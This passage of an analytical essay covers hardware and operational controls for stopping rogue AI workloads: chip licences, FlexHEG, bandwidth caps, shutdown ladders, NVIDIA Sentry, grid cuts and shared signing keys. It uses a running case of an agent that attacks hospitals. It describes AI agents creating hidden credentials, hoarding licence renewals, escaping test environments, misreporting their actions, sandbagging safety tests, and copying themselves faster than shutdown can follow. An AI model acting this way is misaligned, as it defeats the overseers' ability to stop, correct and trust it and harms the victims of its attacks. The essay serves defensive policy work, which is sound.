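*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, as a way to make international rules on AI enforceable. FlexHEG depends on a physical enclosure. In the version described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor are sealed in one enclosure, which might hold several AI chips. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside, and can read all the data and instructions that pass.

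If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key used to sign statements. The circuit can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. False alarms would be expensive, since a jolt in transit might wipe or destroy a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

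The guarantee processor can enforce whatever rules its firmware contains, and those rules expire too. It could, for example, require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. An owner who disconnected the machine to avoid a new rule could then run the chip under the old rules for three months at most.

A plain licence can only let a chip run or stop it. A guarantee processor could apply narrower rules:

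- Small jobs run freely, and only a computation above a certain size needs a licence.
- A large training run must include a standard set of tests, and must stop if the model scores above a limit.
- The chip works only if it can show that it is near a trusted landmark.
- The chip may join only a limited number of others.

The proposal also discusses workloads whose permission can never be revoked. Rules based on tests seem the least reliable, because a developer might train a model to underperform on the tests. The proposal calls this a very difficult open problem.

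Nobody has published a figure for how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip, and Ansari lists this as an open engineering question. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs. A processor that has to read and encrypt all of that must be fast, or the expensive chip will sit idle waiting for it. Encryption on Blackwell already slows the links between GPUs, even though it doesn't have to interpret the data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers repurposing the network interface controller, which already handles a server's network traffic. It also considers both retrofitting existing accelerators and redesigning them.

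ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 FlexHEG reports, but Ansari's April 2026 survey noted that on-chip mechanisms still lacked functional prototypes. Ansari expects them to need research, not just engineering. Some related projects have had support. DoD's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes plans for a prototype secure GPU for military equipment in the field. The GPU would be based on commercial technology and protected against data theft and outside interference. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites proposals for a comprehensive prototype of location checks that use timed messages. These projects could produce useful parts, but neither is a guarantee processor.

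| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it work on chips already sold? | Probably, with an update | No | Perhaps, as a retrofit |
| What checks permission? | One program | Thousands of circuits | One sealed processor |
| What must an attacker defeat? | The firmware, or a signing key | Most of the circuits, or a flaw they share | The enclosure, or a flaw in the processor |
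| What can it decide? | Run, halt or slow down | Run or halt | Any rule the processor can check |
| Can owners save up licences? | Yes, unless someone checks | No, because each answers a fresh nonce | Depends on the rules |

### What the meter counts

Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles because every chip can count them and they roughly measure how long the chip has been powered on. An idle chip therefore uses up its licence almost as fast as a busy one. The count is adequate for deciding whether a smuggled chip may run at all, but it is a poor measure of how much AI work the chip has done.

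A meter would count floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of a model's work. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for these, as well as for memory use, power and traffic to other chips. A chipmaker could add a limit set by the licence. This would be the cheapest method but also the weakest, because the counters are meant for debugging and the chip's firmware interfaces give access to them.

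Even an honest counter sees only its own chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, one chip does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

About 3,200 chips working together would therefore reach the threshold, while each did only 0.03% of the work. Under a cap on individual chips, this would look the same as 3,200 small companies working independently. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the same point about splitting one large run into many small ones.

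Under FlexHEG's proposal, whenever a chip passes on a partial result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed record of the computing that produced it. The next chip's processor adds that chip's work to the record without counting anything twice. The record attached to the finished weights therefore gives the total computing used since training began from random numbers. This would catch a split run, but only if every chip involved had a guarantee processor, because a chip without one could pass on partly trained weights as if they were untrained.

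### Licences for one model and a fixed amount of work

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) moves the licence from the chip to the model. The licence specifies the model's identity, a budget of work, a start and end time, and a policy. The device halts when the budget is used up or the time runs out. The people affected by an AI agent would, in effect, vote on the size of its budget, and a separate safety limit would cap the budget regardless of the vote.

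The budget must be in a unit that hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so a budget of 10²¹ operations is enough for 500 million tokens. If an agent needs a million tokens for one attempt at breaking into a network, it can make 500 attempts before someone has to approve more. A time limit alone would not cap the number of attempts, because the agent could rent more chips.

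The first part of the licence is the difficult one, because the chip would have to rely on an attested loader or a guarantee processor to identify the model it was running. Chandra and colleagues write that offline licensing and FlexHEG now prototype the hardware they need, which is generous because Ansari's survey includes no working prototypes. They add that the hardware can attest that a certain model used a certain amount of computing, but somebody else has to decide whether the result did any harm.

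Petrie mentions a similar extension for the embedded blocks, with licences that permit only particular weights or workloads, but leaves it to future work.

### Limits on how chips connect

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so another approach is to let chips run freely but keep them from forming large groups. RAND's version, the "fixed set", allows fast connections only among chips authorised as a group, or pod. A US request for comments raised the possibility of limiting traffic outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and slower links, along with offline licensing, as conditions the US could attach to exports.

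Such a rule would not affect most customers, because the chips needed to run one copy of a trillion-weight model would fit inside one pod. For the same reason, it would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that is already trained.

Limiting bandwidth between pods of chips may not do much to restrict training either. If each pod has 100 chips and each chip is limited to 1 gigabyte per second outside its pod, the pod can send 100 gigabytes per second, so a one-terabyte set of updates takes ten seconds. If a training step also takes ten seconds, exchanging updates after every step doubles the length of the run, but exchanging them once every hundred steps adds only about 1%.

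Researchers have been working hard to reduce the bandwidth that training needs, mostly to let companies train across distant data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that cut it by a factor of about 100 with comparable results. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models are still far below the frontier. To keep up with these methods, a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and at some point it would interfere with weather models and other scientific work that also needs fast links. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop such AI training but permit the scientific work, and rates limits built into chips as speculative.

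A data centre could impose a limit sooner by using slower cables or physically separating its pods. An inspector would have to make sure nobody changed the cables after the inspection.

### How long a licence should last

Licences for chips involve the same trade-off as leases on weights. A seven-day licence can keep a hospital's chips running through nearly a week's outage, but it may also let a rogue workload run for a week. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or find another way to send the nonces, by satellite or courier.

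Frequent renewal also helps a chip keep running through an outage. An outage stops the chip if the owner has waited until the last hour to renew. If each licence lasts *L* days from the moment it arrives and the owner renews every *r* days, the chip has at least *L* − *r* days left when an outage begins. A chip that the authoriser cuts off can still run for up to *L* days.

| Licence lasts | Owner renews | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after refusal |
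|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | every 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | daily | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | weekly | 23 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | every 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Frequent renewal improves the third column without changing the fourth, which only a shorter licence can improve. A sensible owner would therefore renew as often as the authoriser allowed.

By comparison, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took three days. Even if the authoriser had refused all renewals from the moment the agents got in, a chip with a seven-day licence issued that morning would have kept working until 18 July, five days after the attack ended. A one-day licence would have cut the attack short only if somebody had noticed it on the first day, but OpenAI's staff found the clues in their logs a week later.

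The authoriser can't recall a licence it has already issued. FlexHEG lets it shorten the interval between updates in a crisis, but that change arrives in an update, which an owner with 80 days left on a licence can delay installing until the licence expires. An authoriser that expects to need fast control therefore has to issue short licences even when there is no crisis. It might reasonably issue one-month licences to a hospital with its own servers and one-day licences to a newly founded neocloud.

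The table's figures in days also hold only if the chip measures time. Petrie's firmware counts cycles, so an owner who runs the chip at half speed can use a one-week licence for almost two weeks, though the chip does no more work in total. The embedded blocks count operations, so a smuggled chip could sit unused for a year and keep its allowance, as long as it stayed powered on. A real expiry date requires the same protected clock as a lease on weights.

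Short licences also make the authoriser a more attractive target. An attacker who took its servers offline for two days would stop every chip with a one-day licence, including those in hospitals and power companies. Destroying every copy of the authoriser's signing key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie sensibly recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

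### When the licence runs out on the leased servers

The firm in the running case rents 32 H100s. Embedded blocks would come too late for those chips, so suppose NVIDIA has issued a firmware update and each chip has a seven-day licence, renewed daily. The neocloud traces the hospital's attacker to four servers and sends the authoriser the 32 serial numbers. The authoriser refuses the next renewal, so the agent stops six to seven days later.

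The neocloud could have shut down the virtual machines that afternoon. Expiry is useful if the neocloud refuses to act, has gone bankrupt or is part of the fraud, because the authoriser can still stop the chips without help from anyone on site.

When a chip's licence lapses, everything running on it stops. In this case, that includes the agent and any legitimate work the firm was doing on the same GPUs. No other customers are affected, because the firm rents whole chips. If the neocloud had divided a GPU into seven parts, six other customers could lose service along with the agent. If investigators knew only that the attack came from somewhere inside the neocloud, the authoriser would have to either wait or refuse to renew licences for all the neocloud's chips. For a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs, refusing would stop 9,968 chips that had nothing to do with the attack.

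Because the licence belongs to the chip and not to the tenant, letting it expire may not stop the agent for long. The neocloud's automatic systems treat a GPU that has stopped computing as broken, and may move the customer to a healthy server. That server's chips have valid licences, so the agent would start again. The neocloud therefore also has to block the firm's account, including the credentials that the agent created for itself.

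Renewals would probably pass through the agent's virtual machine, as attestation requests do. The agent could not create new ones, but it could save any that arrived early, which is a good reason for the authoriser not to send several at once.

A licence that named the model and set a computing budget would have worked somewhat better during the weeks before anyone complained. The name would not have helped, because the agent was using the model the firm had declared. But a budget that covered only the firm's normal work would have forced the agent to choose between attacking hospitals and doing the jobs that kept the firm satisfied. The agent could still have rented chips from another cloud, and those chips would have had valid licences of their own.

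## Isolating or stopping a workload that is already running

If somebody decides to stop a chip by letting its licence expire, it may keep working for days. An attack in progress requires something quicker, and most of the quick methods use equipment that clouds already have, such as login systems, network switches and power controls. DW describes the "kill switch" in the US bill as a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes, so it is not a physical switch either.

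Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or the company using the model monitors it.
2. The developer or cloud company revokes credentials or disconnects the system voluntarily.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect it.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

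They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The company that owns the servers appears in the ladder only as a "cloud provider" on the second rung. When the servers are leased, that company has several fast controls of its own, which the table below lists separately. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone with authority has decided to act and knows which machine to act on.

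| Action | Who can do it | Time needed | What else stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to an hour or more | Anything else using the same login | The agent has logins nobody knows about |
| Stop the job or virtual machine | Tenant or cloud company | Seconds to a minute | Other work in the same virtual machine | Automatic systems restart it |
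| Cut the server's network | Cloud company | Seconds to minutes | The tenant's other services on that server | Someone misses a connection |
| Power down the server | Cloud company | Seconds | Everything on the server | The work restarts on another server |
| Shut the site | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility or grid operator | Minutes, after any legal dispute | The building, and perhaps its neighbours | Backup power takes over |

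### What each action does to the agent

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program uses to log in. Revoking one closes a single login and leaves the servers running, but it may not take effect immediately. Many systems issue temporary tokens that stay valid until they expire, often an hour later, unless the operator blocks them separately. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. Security specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend giving every agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, so that staff can withdraw the agent's access without locking out a colleague. This doesn't cover accounts the agent has created for itself.

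A tenant can stop a job through its scheduler. Kubernetes, for example, gives a container 30 seconds by default to shut down before killing it. But the scheduler will start a replacement unless someone also deletes the instruction to run the job. If the agent can tamper with the scheduler, a message that the job has stopped is weak evidence that it has. The cloud company can stop the whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, which the agent can't tamper with unless it has broken into it.

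Sharding makes a running model easier to stop. If one copy of the model is split across two servers, stopping either server halts that copy, because the remaining chips hold only half of the weights.

Cutting the server's network connections is often the best first move, because it ends the agent's contact with its victims and keeps the server's memory and disks intact for investigators. The agent keeps running, as do any programs it has already planted on a hospital's computers. A server usually has several connections, including separate ones for storage and for fast traffic to other servers, and the cloud company has to close every one that leads to the outside.

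The small management computer on the motherboard can switch a server off even when the operating system no longer responds. It normally uses a separate network that tenants can't reach. Switching the power off erases the server's memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions and the keys to its encrypted files, so investigators would want to copy the memory first if the delay is acceptable.

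Shutting down a whole site is far less precise. In the running example, the firm's four servers draw at most about 10 kilowatts each, or 40 kilowatts in total. If the data centre supplies 20 megawatts, shutting it down would cut off about 500 times as much power as necessary. The operator can instead cut power to a single rack, but only if it knows which one, and the neocloud may be the only company that knows.

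Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which software would act without waiting for a person. Automation makes most sense for actions that are narrow and easy to reverse. If a company ran 10,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each day, it would pause ten agents a day by mistake, and staff could review and restart them. The same error rate would be intolerable if each alarm switched off a building. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing even one model could disrupt the businesses that depend on it overnight.

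### A checkpoint on separate hardware

NVIDIA's Sentry, launched in September 2026, runs monitoring and enforcement on a different processor from the agent. An AI agent consists of a language model on GPUs and an ordinary program that sends the model its task and carries out the model's instructions, such as running a command or opening a file. The program must query the model for every new decision, so a checkpoint on the connection between them can observe each step and stop the next one.

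In NVIDIA's design, the agent's program runs on a Vera CPU inside OpenShell, software that isolates agents and limits which files and networks they can use. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor on the server's network path that can inspect and cut traffic independently of the main machine. If an agent takes over the main processor, monitoring still runs on the DPU. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) says it separated the two because agents had broken out of several laboratories' test environments and some had misreported what they did.

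NVIDIA (2026) describes two sources of information in a more technical post from October. A gateway called DOCA Tower inspects traffic in both directions. Sentry also examines the memory in which the agent's program runs, which can reveal that the program has changed or that something else is running beside it. According to the machine-written summary at the top of the post, the encrypted connection terminates at the gateway, which would let the gateway read the requests, and the gateway compares each request with written rules. The summary also describes signed, tamper-evident records kept by the DPU, which would be valuable if the agent falsified its owner's logs.

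Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. Cutting an agent's path to the model is one of the more precise ways to stop it, because the agent's program can't decide its next step without the model, while the GPUs can keep serving other agents.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds". That is plausible for blocking a connection once a rule has identified a forbidden request. Recognising that an agent's behaviour has gradually gone wrong could take much longer, so the figure should not be read as the time from the first misdeed to the shutdown. Help Net Security's account of the launch does not independently support the claim, because it includes a customer's endorsement but no test results.

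Sentry also requires supported hardware, so a neocloud with four-year-old H100 servers would not get its protection by installing an update. NVIDIA includes Sentry in the reference design for its Vera Rubin systems, a blueprint that customers and server makers can build from. OpenShell is less restricted, since it is open-source software that NVIDIA says others can extend to Arm and Intel platforms.

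The owner of the machines decides whether to build the system this way and what the rules permit. Sentry therefore protects an honest operator from its own agent, but gives the public little protection from a dishonest operator. It also can't control a copy of the model on someone else's servers.

Even an honest operator would have to choose the rules carefully. The firm in the running case built its agent for commercial cyber operations, so commands that look like an attack are part of the agent's normal work. A classifier might not reliably distinguish a paid security test from a real attack. A much clearer rule would limit the agent to customers who had agreed to be tested, which would exclude the hospitals.

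### Computers that run on without the grid

Cutting grid power as a last resort may not stop a workload, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, has recorded three large events of this kind in Virginia since 2024.

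The largest such event was on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m. part of a high-voltage line came loose, and protective equipment disconnected the line as intended. Nearby data centres responded to the disturbance by switching to backup power. The first wave took 2,970 megawatts off the grid. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which set off a second wave of 1,099 megawatts. The net transfer was about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of total demand on PJM's system. Dominion, the local utility, reported that its customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings presented alongside Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

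A longer separation occurred in July 2024, when a failed component on another line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by an engineer at Amazon's cloud, explains that many data centres count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, typically stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

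These events are good evidence that large data centres can run for hours without the grid, but they don't show how long a site could keep running if a government kept the grid supply off. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or more and have contracts for refills, so the authorities might also have to stop fuel deliveries.

Someone on site can switch off the batteries and generators, and many computer halls have an emergency power-off control for this purpose. But this requires the operator's cooperation or forced entry. So although a grid cut is meant to work without the operator's help, it may not stop the workload for the first day or so without it.

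Cutting off one 20-megawatt building would hardly affect the grid, but cutting off a whole region would be riskier. The data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw up to about 4,250 megawatts, slightly more than the load that disconnected in July 2026. That event raised frequency and voltage enough that operators had to reduce generation quickly. They would therefore want to disconnect a region in stages. US regulators are drafting standards for how data centres behave during grid disturbances. These should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they don't give anyone a way to stop the computers.

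Legal action is also slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. They see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies involved won't act voluntarily. Forcing internet companies to disconnect a site has similar problems, since they would have to close every network path and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both.

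They argue for cutting power to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware if the developer has proved unwilling or unable to act, the system has compromised the controls, or people cannot agree that the situation is serious enough to act on. They are not considering a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They add that a capable system could cause all of these failures itself, which is a reason to decide beforehand who may take which action.

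### The race between copying and shutdown

All of these actions depend on the model still being where the investigators are looking. As Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, a shutdown is unlikely to work if the agent can restart elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Moving the weights of a one-terabyte model (8,000 gigabits) need not take long.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
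|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

A new copy also needs chips to run on, an account to rent them with and time to load. If the weights are already stored at the second site, or anyone can download them, only these requirements remain.

A simple model shows when shutdowns can keep up. Let *c* be the average time a running copy takes to set up another one, and *s* the average time before somebody finds and stops a copy. Each copy then sets up, on average,

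*R* = *s* / *c*

new copies before it stops. If *R* is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow, and if it is below 1 they die out. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

Suppose that an agent needs 12 hours to set up a copy and that investigators need three days to find and stop each one. *R* is then 72 / 12 = 6, and after three rounds of copying there could be 6³ = 216 new copies in the latest round alone. To contain the agent, investigators would have to cut their own time below 12 hours or raise the agent's above three days. (These times are invented for the example. Nobody has measured them for a real agent spreading in this way.)

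Doubling the time needed to copy a model lowers *R* as much as halving the time needed to find the copy. Slowing the copying may also be easier, since a cloud company can limit outgoing traffic in advance. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their checks on a model's answers could stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. If investigators took nine days to find each copy, about as long as attribution took after the July 2026 attack, *R* would fall from 9 to below 0.05. This holds only if the thief has no faster way to get the weights out. Encrypting the weights so that they work only on approved chips would help more, because a copied file would be useless on any other chip.

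In practice, shortages of chips and money would also limit growth. At 13 H100s per copy and an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each copy would cost $780 a day, so 216 copies would cost about $170,000 a day and occupy 2,808 chips. An agent would need income or stolen accounts to sustain this. Stopping payments and checking new cloud customers could therefore slow its growth considerably.

If investigators stop each copy as they find it, the other copies may detect this and move, but if they wait until they have found them all, the attacks continue and more copies may appear. Police face the same problem with networks of hijacked computers, and often prepare for weeks so that they can seize many servers at once. Waiting makes sense only when investigators find copies faster than the copies spread.

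### Shutting down many sites

In a July 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI activities, Barnett and colleagues divide an emergency response into finding the system, slowing its spread and shutting it down. They also want automatic safeguards in systems such as stock markets and power grids to limit the damage in the meantime. They consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, and they give controls at the data-centre level their highest grade for technical readiness. That grade means only that there are no technological hurdles, and does not take into account whether the operators would agree or a court would make them.

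Finding the system is harder. At best, network addresses lead to a few data centres. But if many copies are running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, the paper warns that tracking them down might be effectively impossible. It suggests that watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a model's text) and other ways of detecting AI writing could help. To slow the spread, it proposes identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms. It also proposes fixing security flaws before an agent can exploit them and running campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with a rogue system.

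The pessimistic case is more realistic for small models than for large ones. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 21 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Linking those cards over ordinary home connections would make the model very slow. A model with eight billion weights, also at 4 bits per weight, needs only 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. The most capable models are therefore the easiest to confine to data centres for now, though better compression and better small models would weaken that advantage.

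Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, explores three drastic options against an AI that has already spread around the world. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage electronics over a very wide area. The second is a global internet shutdown, and the third is a specialised "tool AI" used to counter the rogue one.

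None of these looks like a dependable plan. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage hospitals, water systems and the communications that rescuers need. Interfering with the protocols that separate networks use to exchange traffic might shut down the internet, but 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, summarising Vermeer's work, reports that the number of cables and the built-in redundancy could make a shutdown practically impossible. It also warns that the rogue AI might turn a tool AI to its own advantage. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the copies from communicating, and each would keep running where it was. Barnett and colleagues also mention power cuts, electromagnetic weapons and pervasive cyber weapons, but as subjects for research, and say it is unclear whether shutting down a widely spread system is technically feasible.

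### From alarm to shutdown on the leased servers

The agent in the running example is still in one data centre, as far as anyone knows. The timeline below shows how a shutdown might go if the neocloud cooperates and has kept its logs. All the times are assumed.

| Time after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital's security staff find an intruder and record the network address, port and time |
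| 3 hours | They reach the right team at the neocloud |
| 4 hours | The neocloud traces the address to a virtual machine and the firm's account |
| 4 hours 15 minutes | It finds the account's other three virtual machines and cuts all four off from the network together |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | It revokes the account's credentials and blocks new rentals |
| 6 hours | It has copied the memory and disks, and powers the servers down |
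| Next day | The firm and the developer start comparing the copied weights with their own files |

The neocloud cuts the network before it revokes the credentials, because an agent that lost one login while still online could switch to another. The neocloud also has to disconnect all four machines, not just the one the hospital saw, because the firm's second copy of the model would otherwise stay online.

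The quickest hardware controls would barely shorten this timetable. Identifying and disconnecting the other machines takes fifteen minutes, while reaching the right people and reading logs takes four hours. Cutting the network in milliseconds would save a few minutes at most, whereas a phone number that the neocloud answers at night might save several hours. The agent had already been active for weeks before the alarm, so an earlier alarm would have prevented more harm than any improvement to the response.

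It also had time to copy itself during those weeks. The neocloud should check its traffic records for large transfers out of the four servers, since the size of a transfer is visible even when its contents are encrypted. A terabyte sent in 13 minutes would stand out. Spread over a month, it would average only about 0.4 megabytes per second, which could look like ordinary traffic, so a clean record would make a copy less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

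If the neocloud refuses to help, stopping the workload takes days instead of hours. The data centre's operator could cut the power to the neocloud's racks, but it doesn't know which of them the firm is using and might have to cut off other customers too. The operator may also insist on a court order, which could take, say, three days. An agent that needs 12 hours to set up a new copy could set up six in that time.

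After a successful shutdown, the agent's logins at a few hundred victim organisations still work. Each organisation has to find and remove them, because until then another copy of the agent, or anyone else with the passwords, can use them to get back in.

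## Deciding who holds the controls and how soon they could work

A neocloud can shut down its own servers without anyone's permission. A licence check built into a chip gives that power to an outsider, who may be in another country and have the same power over millions of other chips. Any proposal for such a check therefore has to specify who signs the licences and allow for the years it will take for chips with the check to replace those without it.

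### What could go wrong with each key-holder

The holder of a signing key might misuse it, a thief might copy it, or an accident might destroy every copy. The table compares how each event would affect chips that stop working when their licences expire. The developer's row concerns a different key, which decrypts a model's weights.

| Key-holder | Abuse | Theft | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | It stops a customer's chips, perhaps on its government's orders | Smugglers can license their own chips | Every chip stops when its licence expires |
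| Developer | It cuts off customers who depend on its model | The thief can decrypt any copy of the weights, for good | Encrypted copies become unreadable, but the chips still work |
| One government | It stops chips abroad during a trade dispute or a war | Smugglers can license their own chips | Every chip stops when its licence expires |
| Several parties who sign together | Enough of them have to collude | The thief has to steal several keys | Nothing happens until too few keys are left |

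Someone who steals a licensing key can use it to keep smuggled chips running but not to shut down other people's chips, because the real authoriser goes on renewing their licences. To shut those chips down, a saboteur would have to take the authoriser offline or destroy its key. If chips were instead shut down by a "stop" command, a thief could use one stolen key to shut down every chip that received the command.

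Giving the licensing key to the chipmaker would change the least, since NVIDIA already signs the firmware. But NVIDIA has to obey US law, so a foreign buyer would see little difference between a key held by NVIDIA and one held by the US government. *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 opinion column by Sharma, gives the example of an active defence system that stops working because export rules oblige the manufacturer to disable its chips. Sharma acknowledges that no widely documented case exists of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel admitting that it disabled chips in use over an export violation.

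Abuse could also happen at home. Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture a central authority over computing, and that governments could use that authority to suppress academic or open-source research.

### Keys that several parties hold

Ansari compares shared control to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Under some proposals, a large training run can't start until every party has signed. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a fixed group of governments.

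Suppose nine governments each hold a key. The chip could store nine public keys and count the valid signatures on a licence. Alternatively, the governments could use a threshold signature. Each government holds a share of one private key, and enough of them together can produce a single ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place. The chip then has to check only one signature, which suits very small circuits.

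If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge one. But the chips stop without a renewal, so it takes only

*n* − *k* + 1

refusals to stop them. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which means that making forgery harder also makes it easier for a minority to shut everything down. With nine governments:

| Signatures needed to renew | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys that can go missing harmlessly |
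|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring all nine governments to sign would let any one of them switch off every chip by withholding its signature. If each government independently fails to answer on 5% of days, at least one will be missing on 37% of days. If only six signatures are required, there will be too few on less than one day in a thousand. Requiring five seems a reasonable compromise, since a thief would have to steal five signing keys and a hostile group would need five governments to switch off the chips.

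Ansari gives shared signing the lowest readiness grade because nobody has built a prototype. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, how much delay signing adds and who chooses the signatories. The choice of signatories is probably the hardest to settle, and calculation doesn't help. For example, if close US allies held six of the nine keys, India or Brazil would gain little protection.

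Gomes wants an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But as Ansari points out, the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot disable a nuclear facility remotely. A body that renewed chip licences could disable chips by refusing renewal, and governments have never given the IAEA a comparable power over nuclear sites.

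### The case against a built-in switch

NVIDIA made the best-known case against building such controls into chips in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives the week before over concerns about possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip the US had recently approved for export to China. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, replied in English and Chinese that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. He called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

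NVIDIA had money at stake. It had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if H20 sales had not stopped. The argument is still serious, and it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. An off-switch is useful against a smuggler only if the owner can't remove it, which means an honest hospital can't remove it either, even after someone hostile has taken control of the switch. No update can fully repair a flaw in the silicon, and every chip of that design would have it. The buyer also has to trust every future holder of the key, including future governments.

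Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s. Two federal agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key, so that officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the access feature by guessing a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. The chip found few private buyers, and the government eventually abandoned it.

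The comparison supports NVIDIA in that government designers made a basic mistake in hardware and customers stayed away. But Blaze's attack let users escape the control without letting hackers listen to their calls, so it is better evidence that a built-in switch would fail against determined evaders than that it would help criminals attack honest owners.

Buyers outside the United States have a further reason to object, because a supplier could stop chips they already have from working by refusing to renew the licences. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries, with 49 such regions in the US and China together and 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries already depend on foreign suppliers for new chips, but they can keep using the chips they have if a supplier stops selling to them. A government that fears losing those too may prefer slower chips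 from a country it trusts more, or chips with no licence.

### How far the replies go

Reber objected most strongly to hidden controls, so supporters of licensing can answer part of the objection by publishing the design. Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan and Caliptra as open-source starting points for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders can check its logic. A buyer's engineers could then look for mistakes such as the Clipper Chip's 16-bit check before manufacturing begins.

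Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by tampering with chips during design, manufacture or packaging than by attacking individual chips, because such tampering would affect a whole production run. Buyers could take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design, but this destroys the sampled chips and requires a laboratory that few countries have.

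Shared keys protect against one government acting alone or a thief breaking into one office, but not against a design flaw in every chip. Renewal by quorum does more to address fears of dependence, because a country can have a vote on its own chips, but a country without a seat depends on nine governments instead of one.

Supporters can also point out that buyers already place a lot of trust in NVIDIA, since a malicious firmware update with a valid signature could probably disable a chip today. However, an owner can decline an update, at least for a while, but not an expiry date.

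The objections seem decisive against a secret switch or one controlled by a single government. They are weaker against a published licence with a broad quorum, though buyers have no working example of one to judge.

### The bills of 2026

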